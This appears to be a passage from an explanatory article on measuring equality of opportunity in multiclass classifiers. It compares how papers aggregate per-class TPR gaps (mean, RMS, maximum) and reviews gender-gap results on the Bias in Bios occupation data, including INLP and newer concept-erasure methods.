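Half the row total is the share of one group's members in that class who would need a different predicted label for the two groups' rows to match. This share is always at least as large as the TPR gap, so the whole-matrix score is always at least as high as the diagonal score.

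With ten people, two of the groups have no members in one of the classes. Filling each missing row with rates of one third reproduces the published results, so both scores partly reflect rates that don't come from the data.

For the occupation classifier, the same arithmetic gives a diagonal score of 0 and a whole-matrix score of 0.1, the average of 0.3 for the surgeons' row and 0 for each of the other two rows. Holistic AI treats values below 0.1 as fair, so the classifier narrowly fails. If it had 28 classes and mistreated only the surgeons, the score would be about 0.01, which counts as fair, even though the surgeons would be treated no better.

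Academic papers are no more consistent in naming the diagonal condition. Grazioso and colleagues hold that equality of opportunity does not generalise beyond two classes and call the condition "Diagonal Equality". *Biased Heritage* (2025), which studies facial expression recognition, calls it "Multiclass Equality of Opportunity". *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) also calls it "Overall Accuracy", which is misleading because equal TPRs do not guarantee equal overall accuracy. The occupation classifier has equal TPRs for women and men, but it would be more accurate overall for whichever sex had the higher proportion of nurses, the class it recognises best.

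### When no class is plainly the good one

People generally want a loan or a college place, but when the classes are occupations, none of them is the advantaged outcome in that sense. Per-class parity instead treats being classified correctly as the benefit for members of every class, so the criterion is no longer about access to something desirable.

In some tasks, the person being classified would prefer an incorrect label. If a triage system wrongly labels a routine complaint urgent, the patient may be seen sooner. The serious failure is a missed emergency, and Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 90% of emergencies in one group and 60% in another. Per-class parity treats equal recognition of routine cases as just as important as equal recognition of emergencies.

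When the classes are ordered, the direction of a mistake also matters. Grazioso and colleagues describe a lender that sorts applicants into prime, subprime and reject, and that wrongly rejects 15% of subprime applicants in one group and 45% in another. Suppose it classifies half of the subprime applicants in each group correctly. It then upgrades the remaining 35% in the first group and 5% in the second to prime. The TPR gap for subprime applicants is zero, even though most mistakes help applicants in the first group and hurt those in the second.

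Putzel and Lee make a similar point about predicting how soon someone will reoffend. Predicting three years is a much worse error when the truth is one year than when it is two, so they recommend the whole-matrix definition there. They think the diagonal may be enough when every outcome is good, as when a college sorts students it has already accepted into an honours programme, a scholarship or an ordinary place. Even then, the diagonal seems too weak a test. If the college correctly identifies 70% of the students who merit honours in each group, but gives the other 30% scholarships in one group and ordinary places in the other, the second group loses money.

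*Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification* proposes another approach, in which the user names "sensitive labels" when only some classes matter. A hospital could then require parity only for emergencies. This stays closer to the original idea of an advantaged outcome, but the result depends on which labels the user chooses.

### Tasks with several labels at once

In a multi-class task, each person receives exactly one label. In a multi-label task, the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, and several may be yes. Chest X-rays are a standard example because one image can show several conditions or none. *CheXclusion* (2020) computes a TPR gap for each diagnostic label by subtracting the rate for male patients from the rate for female patients. For attributes with more than two groups, it subtracts the median of the groups' rates from each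 group's rate.

Parity in the resulting table of labels by groups guarantees less than parity in the table for occupations, although the two tables look the same. A multi-class classifier that labels everybody a surgeon has a TPR of 1 for surgeons and 0 for every other occupation, but a multi-label classifier can attach every diagnosis to every image and achieve a TPR of 1 for all labels in all groups. Equal TPRs therefore place no limit on a multi-label classifier's false positives, even when there are only two labels. *Looking Beyond What You See* (2024), another study of chest X-rays, accounts for both kinds of error by taking the range of TPRs and the range of FPRs across groups for each label, keeping the larger, and averaging over the labels.

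In *Fairly Accurate*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025) study a multi-label task in which the labels are demographic groups. Their system identifies which groups a social media post is about, and one post may concern several. They argue that no label is the advantaged one and that mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse. They therefore aim for equal accuracy across the groups instead of equalized odds, and they prove that under realistic conditions, such as unequal base rates, a system can't achieve both.

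Equal accuracy also has a weakness when a label is rare. If 5% of posts concern a particular group, a system that never detects that group is still correct on 95% of posts. Its accuracy for that group could match its accuracy for a group it detects well, even though its TPR for the first group is 0.

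## How are the class gaps combined into one score?

A classifier that sorts people into 28 occupations has 28 TPR gaps between women and men. To compare it with another classifier, researchers usually reduce the gaps to one number, a step that Han and colleagues call class-wise aggregation. The usual choice is the root mean square (RMS):

RMS TPR gap = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_C²) / C]

Here C is the number of classes and g₁ is the gap for the first class. The formula squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root.

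Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used this score to compare methods for reducing race and gender gaps in an occupation classifier. They preferred it to a plain average because squaring gives larger gaps more weight, and they cared more about reducing larger biases. They also reported the largest single gap as a worst-case measure. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, used the same collection of online biographies but took the plain mean of the absolute gaps.

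### Three averages from one formula

The plain mean, the RMS and the maximum are all generalized means, the family that Han and colleagues also use for combining groups. For absolute gaps g₁ to g_C and an exponent p, the generalized mean is

M_p = [(g₁^p + g₂^p + … + g_C^p) / C]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the mean, and with p = 2 it is the RMS. As p grows, the result approaches the largest gap. Raising p never lowers the result, so the mean is at most the RMS, which is at most the largest gap. All three are equal when every class has the same gap.

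The choice of exponent can determine which of two classifiers looks fairer. Suppose classifier A has a gap of 0.10 in each of four classes, while classifier B has no gap in three classes and a gap of 0.30 in the fourth.

| Score | Exponent | Model A | Model B | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.10 | 0.075 | B |
| RMS | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | A |
| Maximum | ∞ | 0.10 | 0.30 | A |

The ranking of the two models reverses at an exponent of about 1.26. Romanov and colleagues use the RMS because it gives larger gaps extra weight, but any exponent above 1 does that, so their reason doesn't support 2 in particular. With an exponent of 1.1, for example, model B would score 0.085 and still look fairer than model A.

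What the RMS adds to the mean is a penalty for unevenness, because

RMS² = mean² + variance of the gaps across classes

Model A's gaps are all equal, so its RMS equals its mean. Model B's squared RMS is the sum of its squared mean, 0.0056, and its variance, 0.0169, so most of its score comes from the disparity being concentrated in one class.

The exponent also affects which gaps a developer has reason to shrink. Suppose a classifier's gaps include 0.30 and 0.10, and the developer can shrink one of these two by 0.05. The plain mean falls by the same amount either way. The sum of squares falls by 0.0275 if the developer shrinks the larger gap and by 0.0075 if they shrink the smaller one. The maximum falls only if they shrink the classifier's largest gap.

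People in the fourth class have reason to prefer model A, and everyone else has reason to prefer model B, so the scores alone don't show which model is fairer. Choosing an exponent means deciding how much extra weight a concentrated disadvantage deserves.

Such reversals also occur in real results. Romanov and colleagues tested two versions of a training penalty, each at two strengths. The classifier with the smallest RMS race gap, 0.047, had a largest gap of 0.114. Another had an RMS gap of 0.048 and a largest gap of 0.109. These differences are too small to matter much, but the best classifier depends on which score is used.

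Publishing the RMS and the maximum together also shows how concentrated the disparity is. Before any correction, Romanov and colleagues' occupation classifier had an RMS gender gap of 0.173 and a largest gap of 0.511, so one of the 28 occupations accounted for almost a third of the sum of squared gaps. On census data with two income classes, the RMS was 0.299 and the largest gap was 0.303, so both classes must have had gaps of about 0.30.

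The RMS also depends on the number of classes. A single gap of 0.30 gives an RMS of 0.15 if the other three classes have no gap, but only 0.057 if the other 27 classes have none. RMS values from tasks with four and 28 classes are therefore not comparable, even though the people in the affected class are treated the same way in both tasks.

### Should every class count equally?

The standard formula gives each class the same weight, however few people are in it. In the training data that Han and colleagues use for occupation classification, 21,715 of the 72,578 biographies are of professors and 221 are of rappers, but the gap for rappers counts as much as the gap for professors.

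The alternative is to weight each gap by the share of people in the class. Suppose the fourth class makes up 2% of the data. Model B's weighted mean is then 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, while model A's is still 0.10. Weighting changes the verdict of the RMS as well, since model B's weighted RMS is √(0.02 × 0.30²), or about 0.04. Only the maximum still favours model A. (The weighted formula printed in *Fair Enough* also divides by the number of classes. This must be a slip, because the weighted mean of four gaps of 0.10 would then be 0.025.)

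The argument for weighting is that the score then reflects how many people are affected. Suppose there are 10,000 people, each class is split evenly between two groups, and the same group has the lower rate wherever the true positive rates differ. Model A fails to recognise 500 more people in the disadvantaged group than in the other. With model B the difference is only 30 people, all in the fourth class.

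But a rare class can still matter most, as emergencies may in a triage system. Frequency weights also depend on how the data was collected. The biographies come from the web, and about 30% of them describe professors, far more than professors' share of the workforce. Weighting by frequency would therefore make each occupation's effect on the score depend on how often its members post biographies online.

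The original definition of equality of opportunity is an extreme case of weighting because, as Han and colleagues point out, it gives all the weight to the advantaged class. In the loan example, the gap is 0.2 for would-be repayers and 0 for would-be defaulters. The original definition gives a score of 0.2, while the plain mean of the two gaps is 0.1 and the RMS is 0.14. Equal weights are hard to defend when one class matters much more than the others, but they seem a reasonable default when no class does, as with occupations, provided that readers can also see the individual gaps.

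### What one number leaves out

Squaring a gap, or taking its absolute value, removes the sign, so the score doesn't show which group is worse off. Suppose one classifier recognises women 10 percentage points less often than men in each of four classes. A second classifier does this in two of the classes and recognises men 10 points less often in the other two. Both have an RMS gap of 0.10.

Averaging the signed gaps would distinguish these classifiers, giving 0.10 for the first and 0 for the second. But the signed average is worse as a main score, because gaps of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel and the second classifier gets the same score as one with no gaps. It works better as a supplement that shows whether the disadvantage falls mainly on one group.

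The score also doesn't depend on which class has which gap. Model B's gap of 0.30 could affect surgeons or DJs, and its RMS would be 0.15 either way, though the consequences in recruitment could be very different.

The score also doesn't reflect how often the classifier recognises members of a class correctly. TPRs of 0.95 and 0.85 give the same gap as TPRs of 0.15 and 0.05. Han and colleagues compare two versions of one occupation classifier, saved after five and nine passes through the training data, across four groups defined by gender and by whether a person's home country is wealthy. For paralegals, the five-pass version has smaller gaps but substantially lower TPRs in all four groups. A score based on gaps would rank it higher, although paralegals in every group would be better off with the nine-pass version.

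Finally, the score doesn't show which wrong labels a classifier assigns. The occupation classifier that labels misclassified female surgeons as nurses and misclassified male surgeons as physicians has an RMS of 0, since its TPRs match for women and men. Prost and colleagues also report the average of the per-class gaps in true negative rates, which would detect this difference. Each class's gap is the same size as its gap in one-versus-rest FPRs. In the surgeon example, the gaps are 0 for surgeons and 0.15 each for nurses and physicians, so the average is 0.10.

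With many classes, though, the average gap in true negative rates becomes very small, because nearly everyone is outside any given class. In Prost and colleagues' uncorrected classifier, it was 0.0031, compared with 0.091 for true positive rates. A reader could dismiss 0.0031 as negligible even if the misdirected errors were serious.

### A perfect score for a useless classifier

A classifier that labels everyone a professor has a TPR of 1 for professors and 0 for every other occupation, in every group. All its gaps are therefore 0, and so is its score, whatever the exponent or weights. A lender who refuses everyone satisfies equality of opportunity in the same way, because the TPR is equal across groups.

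Methods for reducing bias can push a classifier towards this result. Romanov and colleagues found that they could reduce the RMS gender gap on the census data to zero only by letting the balanced TPR, the unweighted average of the per-class TPRs, fall to 50%, which they call unacceptably low. With two classes, a classifier that gives everyone the same label or assigns labels by coin toss also scores 50%.

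Han and colleagues' tests of INLP, a method that repeatedly removes information about the sensitive group from the numerical representation of a text, give an even clearer case. When they selected the version with the best fairness score, it had a perfect fairness score of 100 on the test data but an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up 29.9% of the training data, so the classifier was probably labelling nearly everyone a professor.

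*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about representations. Converting every person's data into the same constant removes all information about the group, but it also removes everything useful for the task. The training method therefore combines a penalty for dependence on the group with the ordinary loss for wrong predictions.

When researchers report accuracy beside the gap, a total collapse is easy to spot, but a partial one is harder. Suppose model B's fourth class makes up 2% of the data, with TPRs of 0.85 and 0.55 in two groups of equal size, and nobody outside the class receives its label. If the classifier stops using that label, it misclassifies everyone in the class, so both TPRs fall to 0 and the gap of 0.30 disappears. The RMS drops from 0.15 to a perfect 0, while accuracy falls by only 1.4 percentage points.

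The balanced TPR would reveal this change by falling 17.5 points. Romanov and colleagues report the balanced TPR for every classifier they compare. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, report macro F1, which is also suitable. It combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the results with equal weight for every class. Overall accuracy alone is not enough when some classes are rare.

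### Comparing scores from different papers

Papers that report a "TPR gap" often calculate it in different ways. In their 2022 paper on adversarial learning, Han and colleagues add up the absolute deviations of the groups' TPRs from the overall TPR in each class. They then take the RMS of these sums over the classes and subtract it from 1 to get a "fairness" score. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses twice the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses the simple difference between two groups' TPRs.

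| Source | Gap within a class | Over classes | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanov and colleagues | Difference between two groups | RMS | Fraction |
| Prost and colleagues | Absolute difference between two groups | Mean | Fraction |
| Shen and colleagues | Absolute difference between two groups | RMS | Percentage |
| Han and colleagues (2022) | Sum of deviations from the overall TPR | RMS | 1 minus the gap, as a percentage |
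| Shi and colleagues | Difference between two groups | RMS | Percentage |
| Shao and colleagues | Twice the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs | RMS | Percentage |

With only two groups, most of these scores differ only in how they express the same result. The sum of the deviations and twice the standard deviation both equal the gap between the groups. Model B would therefore score 0.15, 15 or 85 under the five RMS versions, and a reader can convert any of these numbers into the others. The plain mean can't be converted this way.

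With more groups, the formulas diverge. In the biography data, 73% of surgeons are men from wealthy countries, 12% are men from other countries, 13% are women from wealthy countries and 2% are women from other countries. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the surgeons in the largest group and 70% in each of the others. The results for this class are:

| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of deviations from the overall TPR | 0.49 |
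| Highest TPR minus lowest | 0.20 |
| Twice the standard deviation | 0.17 |

The sum is so large partly because the overall TPR, 0.846, is close to the largest group's rate. Each of the three smaller groups is therefore 0.146 below the overall TPR, and the sum includes that shortfall three times.

With more than two groups, a sum of deviations can exceed 1, which makes the fairness score negative even though it looks like a percentage. For example, if two of four equally large groups have a TPR of 1 and the other two have a TPR of 0, the deviations add up to 2, and "1 minus the gap" is −1.

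Directly comparing the gaps published for the biography data could be misleading. Shen and colleagues report a gap of 16.68 for a classifier trained without any correction. The adversarial-learning paper by Han and colleagues reports a fairness of 55.54 for its uncorrected classifier, which means a gap of 44.46. Both classifiers are about 82% accurate. But Shen and colleagues compare two groups, while Han and colleagues compare four and add up the deviations. The two teams also used different training data and text features, so we can't tell from these figures which classifier treats women and men more equally.

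Shao and colleagues double the standard deviation to put attributes with two groups and attributes with more groups on the same scale, but this works only roughly. Their formula gives 0.20 if one of two groups has a TPR of 0.6 and the other 0.8. It gives 0.16 if one of five groups has a TPR of 0.6 and the other four have 0.8, though the disadvantaged group is just as far behind. Comparing their scores for gender, with two groups, and country, with five, therefore requires some care.

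A plain mean can't be converted into an RMS without the individual gaps. Prost and colleagues' mean of 0.091 over 28 occupations would correspond to an RMS of 0.091 if every occupation had the same gap, but about 0.28 if three occupations had equal gaps and the rest had none. Romanov and colleagues' RMS of 0.173 lies between these values, so we can't conclude from the two scores that their classifier was nearly twice as biased.

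For tasks with two classes, some papers average the gaps over both classes and others use only the positive one. Shi and colleagues, in the paper on subspace decomposition, define their score over all the classes but test it on two-class data. Under their definition, the lender's score would be 14.1%, compared with 20% under the original definition of equality of opportunity. Shao and colleagues also include both classes when they predict whether an answer on a question-and-answer website is helpful. In both papers, a perfect score therefore means that the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

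Two published scores are comparable only if they use the same test data, classes, and groups, and the same formula at both steps. The reader then only has to convert any scores reported as percentages or subtracted from 1.

### A checklist for reporting

*Fair Enough* proposes a checklist to reduce this confusion. Han and colleagues ask researchers to report:

1. statistics of the dataset, such as the joint distribution of classes and groups and the size of each part of the data
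2. the rate they compare, such as the TPR
3. the basic unit, which may be each group's own rate (the "score"), its distance from the average (the "gap") or its ratio to the average
4. how they combine the groups within each class, and why
5. how they combine the classes, and why

The choice depends first on whether the user cares more about how well each group does or how far apart the groups are. For how well each group does, Han and colleagues recommend the groups' own rates. For the distance between groups, they recommend gaps if the user wants to keep the original scale and ratios if relative differences matter more.

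The user then decides whether to measure the extremes or the overall variation. They use the lowest rate or the largest gap for extremes, and a generalized mean with an exponent such as 1 or 2 for variation in gaps.

Han and colleagues give much less guidance on combining classes. They say only that the options closely resemble those for ordinary performance measures, where a plain mean over classes is called "macro" averaging. This would not be enough to choose between model A and model B. They do acknowledge that the choice of measure should depend on the application and involve stakeholders or policymakers. In their own experiments they follow the checklist, explaining that they add up the gaps to treat all groups equally and use the RMS to focus on the less fair classes.

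Later papers follow the checklist unevenly. Shao and colleagues follow it most closely. They publish the number of people in each group, state both formulas and give a reason for each step. They say they use the RMS because it penalises disparities in both the helpful and the unhelpful class, but a plain mean of absolute gaps would do that too. Shi and colleagues' subspace paper gives a complete formula but doesn't explain why it uses the RMS. *Deep Fair Learning* mentions a "classwise TPR-RMS gap" in its main text but defines it only in an appendix.

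Neither Shao and colleagues nor the subspace paper cites *Fair Enough*, so where they do what it recommends, they may have done so independently. The three papers show that some researchers still publish the RMS without explaining why large gaps should count for more, or why by exactly that much, but three papers are too few to show how the whole field reports its results.

Han and colleagues also suggest publishing a confusion matrix for each group. For 28 occupations and four groups, that is 4 × 28², or 3,136 numbers, far fewer than the roughly 40,000 biographies in the test data. The raw counts are hard to interpret at a glance because some occupations are much larger than others. But readers can use them to calculate the mean, RMS or maximum gap under any weighting, and to see which groups have lower true positive rates in each occupation and which wrong labels their members receive.

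## What has the score shown on occupation classifiers?

Most of the published RMS TPR gaps for occupation classifiers were measured on one collection of online biographies, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) assembled for *Bias in Bios*. They were concerned about recruitment, because recruiters often browse people's websites to work out what they do, and software that does this for them could overlook qualified people of one gender more often than the other.

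The team searched the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept 28 common occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies in English. The number per occupation ranged from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors. The true label comes from the opening sentence, and the person's gender comes from the pronouns. The classifier must predict the occupation from only the rest of the biography. For Nancy Lee, it must predict "nurse" from text about her degree and her work in patient support.

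De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers on 65% of the biographies and tested them on 25%. They tried three ways of turning text into numbers:

- A bag of words records which words occur.
- Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the classifier uses their average.
- A recurrent neural network reads the words in order and learns which ones to weigh most heavily.

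They ran each version twice, once on the full text and once after deleting the person's first name and eleven gendered words, such as "she", "his" and "Mr".

### The gaps follow the gender balance

For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted men's TPR from women's and compared this gap with the share of women in the occupation. These are the correlations:

| Text representation | With gender words | Without gender words |
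|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Within an occupation, the classifiers tend to recognise members of the minority gender less reliably than members of the majority gender. This pattern hardly depends on the text representation, which suggests that it comes more from the data than from any one kind of model.

To isolate the effect of gender words, the team removed first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as "she" and "he", leaving the rest unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent network. The bag-of-words classifier had labelled some female surgeons as physicians or professors, but labelled them as surgeons when their biographies used male pronouns. Some male paralegals were no longer labelled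 attorneys after the swap to female pronouns.

The swap measures the effect of the swapped words, not of the person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that someone of the other gender might have had a biography that differed in other ways too.

### How a gap compounds an imbalance

Suppose women make up a share π of an occupation. Among the people in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, women's share is

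π × TPR of women / [π × TPR of women + (1 − π) × TPR of men]

The denominator is the overall TPR for the occupation, a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so it lies between them. If women have the lower TPR, the formula multiplies π by a number below 1, and women's share falls. If women were already the minority, the classifier compounds the imbalance.

Surgeons are the main example in *Bias in Bios*. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, and the bag-of-words classifier with gender words has a TPR of 54.5% for women and 71% for men. For 10,000 surgeons, that gives:

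| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surgeons | 1,460 | 8,540 | 14.6% |
| Correctly labelled surgeons | 796 | 6,063 | 11.6% |

The ratio of women to men is multiplied by 54.5/71, or 0.77. Compounding therefore depends on the TPR ratio, so it can differ between two occupations with the same TPR gap. With a gap of 0.2, TPRs of 0.6 and 0.8 give a factor of 0.75, while 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.78.

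The 11.6% is the share of women among correctly labelled surgeons. A recruiter's list of everyone labelled "surgeon" would also include people from other occupations whom the classifier mislabelled, and their gender mix could raise or lower the share of women. Equal TPRs would keep women at 14.6% of the correctly labelled surgeons, which would prevent the compounding but leave the original imbalance unchanged.

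De-Arteaga and colleagues connect the result to "compounding injustice", an idea from political philosophy. On this view, people have a general duty not to harm someone through an action that is informed by, and adds to, an earlier injustice against that person. The argument applies only where past injustice, such as discrimination, caused the imbalance, which the formula cannot establish.

They also simulated repeated use of such classifiers. The candidates in each round were the people the classifier had labelled correctly in the round before. The team predicted each new gap from the new share of women, and the imbalances grew over ten rounds. Even if the surgeon TPRs stayed fixed, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 9.2% after two rounds and 4.4% after five. But the simulation assumes that everyone the classifier misses leaves the pool and that nobody joins it, so it illustrates the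 direction of the effect but is a poor forecast for any real profession.

### What deleting the gender words changed

Deleting names and gendered words shrank the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same. Romanov and colleagues later measured the effect with a single score, using a simple classifier whose only input is which words occur in a biography. The RMS gender gap fell by more than a third, from 0.173 on the full text to 0.111 on the edited text, while the balanced TPR changed only from 0.788 to 0.785. Even after the deletions, the largest gap was 0.385, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' correlations remained above 0.7.

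The edited biographies still contain information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from them, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations so that occupation itself did not indicate gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The words that best predicted gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". The recurrent occupation classifier gave more weight to "women" when trained without explicit gender words than when trained with them, apparently as a substitute for those words. This happened even in occupations with little or no TPR gap, so using gender information does not always produce a gap.

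De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two explanations for the remaining differences. Women and men in the same occupation may describe themselves differently, or they may specialise in different parts of the work. The study can't separate the two explanations, which call for different responses. A recruiter might reasonably want software to detect that someone specialises in women's health, but not to rate her as less likely to be a surgeon because of it.

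### The first single scores

Romanov and colleagues wanted to shrink the gaps without collecting anyone's gender or race. Names are correlated with both, so they penalised the classifier during training if its confidence in the correct occupation varied with the person's name. The classifier doesn't need names after training. One version of the penalty sorts names into clusters and compares the classifier's confidence across them. The other measures the covariance between that confidence and the name's embedding.

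| Text | RMS gender gap, no penalty | Best RMS gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full biographies | 0.173 | 0.165 |
| Gender words deleted | 0.111 | 0.107 |

On the full biographies, the penalty that brought the RMS gender gap down to 0.165 also lowered the balanced TPR from 0.788 to 0.781. These averages support Romanov and colleagues' claim that their method reduces race and gender bias simultaneously, but the effect is small. The penalty cut the RMS gender gap by about 5%, whereas deleting first names and pronouns cut it by 36%.

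Overfitting seems to be part of the problem. On the edited text, doubling the strength of the clustering penalty raised the RMS gap on new biographies from 0.107 to 0.112, although the gap on the training biographies was only 0.05.

The RMS race gap fell from 0.051 to 0.047 on the full text. These figures are harder to interpret because the biographies don't state anyone's race. Romanov and colleagues assigned each person to "white" or "non-white" at random, with a probability based on their first name and surname. Wrong assignments mix the two groups, so the real race gap may well be larger than 0.051.

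### Removing gender from the representation

A year later, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, obtained much larger reductions with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method changes the vector, or list of numbers, that represents each biography:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. It learns a list of weights, w, and bases its guess on the weighted sum w·x.
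2. Remove the part of each vector that points along w, using x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) × w. The weighted sum is now 0 for every biography, so this gender classifier has nothing left to work with.
3. Train a new gender classifier on the changed vectors and remove its direction as well.
4. Continue until no linear classifier can predict gender better than always guessing the more common one, or for a fixed number of rounds.
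5. Retrain the final layer of the occupation classifier on the changed vectors.

For example, if x = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum is 2. Step 2 changes x to (0.8, −0.6), which gives a weighted sum of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The nullspace of w is the set of all vectors whose weighted sum is 0.

One round isn't enough because many directions encode gender. In a separate test on word embeddings, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly before any directions were removed. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered its accuracy to 80.7%, while removing ten directions learned by INLP lowered it to 54.4%.

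For occupation classification, Ravfogel and colleagues also changed the method, training the gender classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. They did this because a TPR gap compares women and men within an occupation, and gender can be hidden in a dataset overall but still detectable among nurses, for example.

They tested INLP on the biographies with a bag of words, the sum of each biography's FastText word embeddings, and BERT, a language model that converts text into vectors. They left names and pronouns in the text.

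| | Bag of words | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 78.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy after | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| RMS gender gap before | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| RMS gender gap after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Correlation with share of women before | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Correlation with share of women after | 0.670 | 0.425 | 0.470 |

INLP almost halved the RMS gap with BERT, but accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. With the bag of words, accuracy rose and the RMS gap fell by 39%, only slightly more than the 36% that Romanov and colleagues' figures imply for deleting the gender words. INLP's advantage is clearer in the correlation, which it reduced to 0.425 with word embeddings, compared with 0.71 in *Bias in Bios* after the gender words were deleted.

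INLP only protects against linear classifiers. After 35 rounds on the word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen to 49.3%, but a small neural network's was still 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues also say that hiding gender does not, in general, guarantee equality of opportunity, though the two improved together in their results on these data.

### A controlled test with tweets

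The biographies cannot show whether an occupation's gender balance causes its TPR gap, since occupations differ in many other ways. Ravfogel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they set the balance themselves.

The experiment used tweets labelled as happy or sad, based on their emojis, and as African American English or Standard American English. The data always contained equal numbers of each sentiment and each dialect, but the mix of dialects within each sentiment varied. At a ratio of 0.7, for instance, 70% of happy tweets and 30% of sad tweets were in African American English.

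| Ratio | TPR gap before INLP | TPR gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 76% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 78% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 81% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 84% | 67% |

Changing only the mix raised the gap from 0.19 to 0.45. This is evidence that an uneven mix can itself produce TPR gaps, and it is better evidence than the correlations. An uneven mix can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap was already 0.19 when the mix was even.

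Accuracy before INLP rose with the imbalance, probably because dialect became a useful shortcut. At a ratio of 0.8, a classifier that guessed sentiment from dialect alone would be right 80% of the time on data with the same mix. Some of the 17 percentage points of accuracy that INLP removed at that ratio therefore came from stereotyping, and would have been of little use on tweets with a different mix.

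### What the RMS leaves out of the pattern

The compounding result depends on which group has the lower TPR in which occupation, and the RMS records neither the group nor the occupation. Suppose we swap the two surgeon TPRs, so that the classifier recognises 71% of female surgeons and 54.5% of male ones. The absolute gap is still 0.165, so the RMS doesn't change. But women now make up 18.2% of the correctly labelled surgeons instead of 11.6%, so the classifier no longer compounds the imbalance, though it still violates equality of opportunity.

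The correlation with the share of women captures this pattern but does not measure the size of the gaps. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its size, the correlation would be exactly the same. The correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 after gender words were deleted are therefore compatible with a real improvement, which the correlations alone would not show.

The slope of the line relating the gap to the share of women reflects both the size of the gaps and how closely they follow that share. It equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the gaps, divided by the standard deviation of the shares. If the signed gaps average roughly zero across occupations, their standard deviation is about the same as the RMS gap. On that assumption, INLP reduced the slope for BERT by nearly three quarters, a larger proportional drop than in either the RMS gap or the correlation. *Bias in Bios* still reports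 the gaps most clearly, in a plot with one point for each occupation.

### Newer ways of erasing gender

INLP is now mainly a baseline for other methods. In *Deep Fair Learning*, whose experiments also use BERT vectors and the RMS gap, Shi and colleagues compared it with nine other methods on the biographies. Here are six of their results, with gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gender gap |
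|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.8% | 15.6 |
| INLP | 71.7% | 9.7 |
| RLACE | 77.2% | 13.2 |
| LAFTR-EO-CE | 78.8% | 12.4 |
| CFair-EO | 78.4% | 8.9 |
| Deep Fair Learning | 77.9% | 9.0 |

RLACE, like INLP, removes linear traces of gender. The last three methods train a new representation meant to hide gender among people with the same occupation. CFair-EO and LAFTR-EO-CE train it against an opponent network, while Deep Fair Learning directly penalises statistical dependence between the representation and gender.

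INLP's gap is close to the 9.5 points that Ravfogel and colleagues found, but it loses more accuracy, at 8 points. CFair-EO and Deep Fair Learning reach slightly smaller gaps while losing less than 2 points of accuracy. The difference between those two is well within the variation across repeated runs, and CFair-EO dates from 2020, so the best score on this test has hardly improved since then.

*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) applies the same RMS measure to vectors from Llama-2 7B, a larger language model. Its method shifts the two genders' vectors towards each other. The paper reports smaller gaps in every occupation and, in many cases, a lower score than LEACE or MiMiC. LEACE erases linear information in one step, and MiMiC matches the averages and covariances of the two groups.

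Other recent work aims to hide gender from nonlinear classifiers as well. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn each vector into a new one that is independent of gender, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from the new one and the person's gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can drop gender while keeping everything else.

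Simai and colleagues score the method on the biographies by how accurately one new classifier recovers gender, which they call leakage, and how accurately another predicts occupation. With BERT vectors, gender accuracy was about 56%, close to chance, and occupation accuracy was about 74%. The best competing method reached 61% for occupation at the same level of leakage. With Llama-3.2-1B vectors, occupation accuracy rose to about 81%, but gender accuracy also rose, to about 63%.

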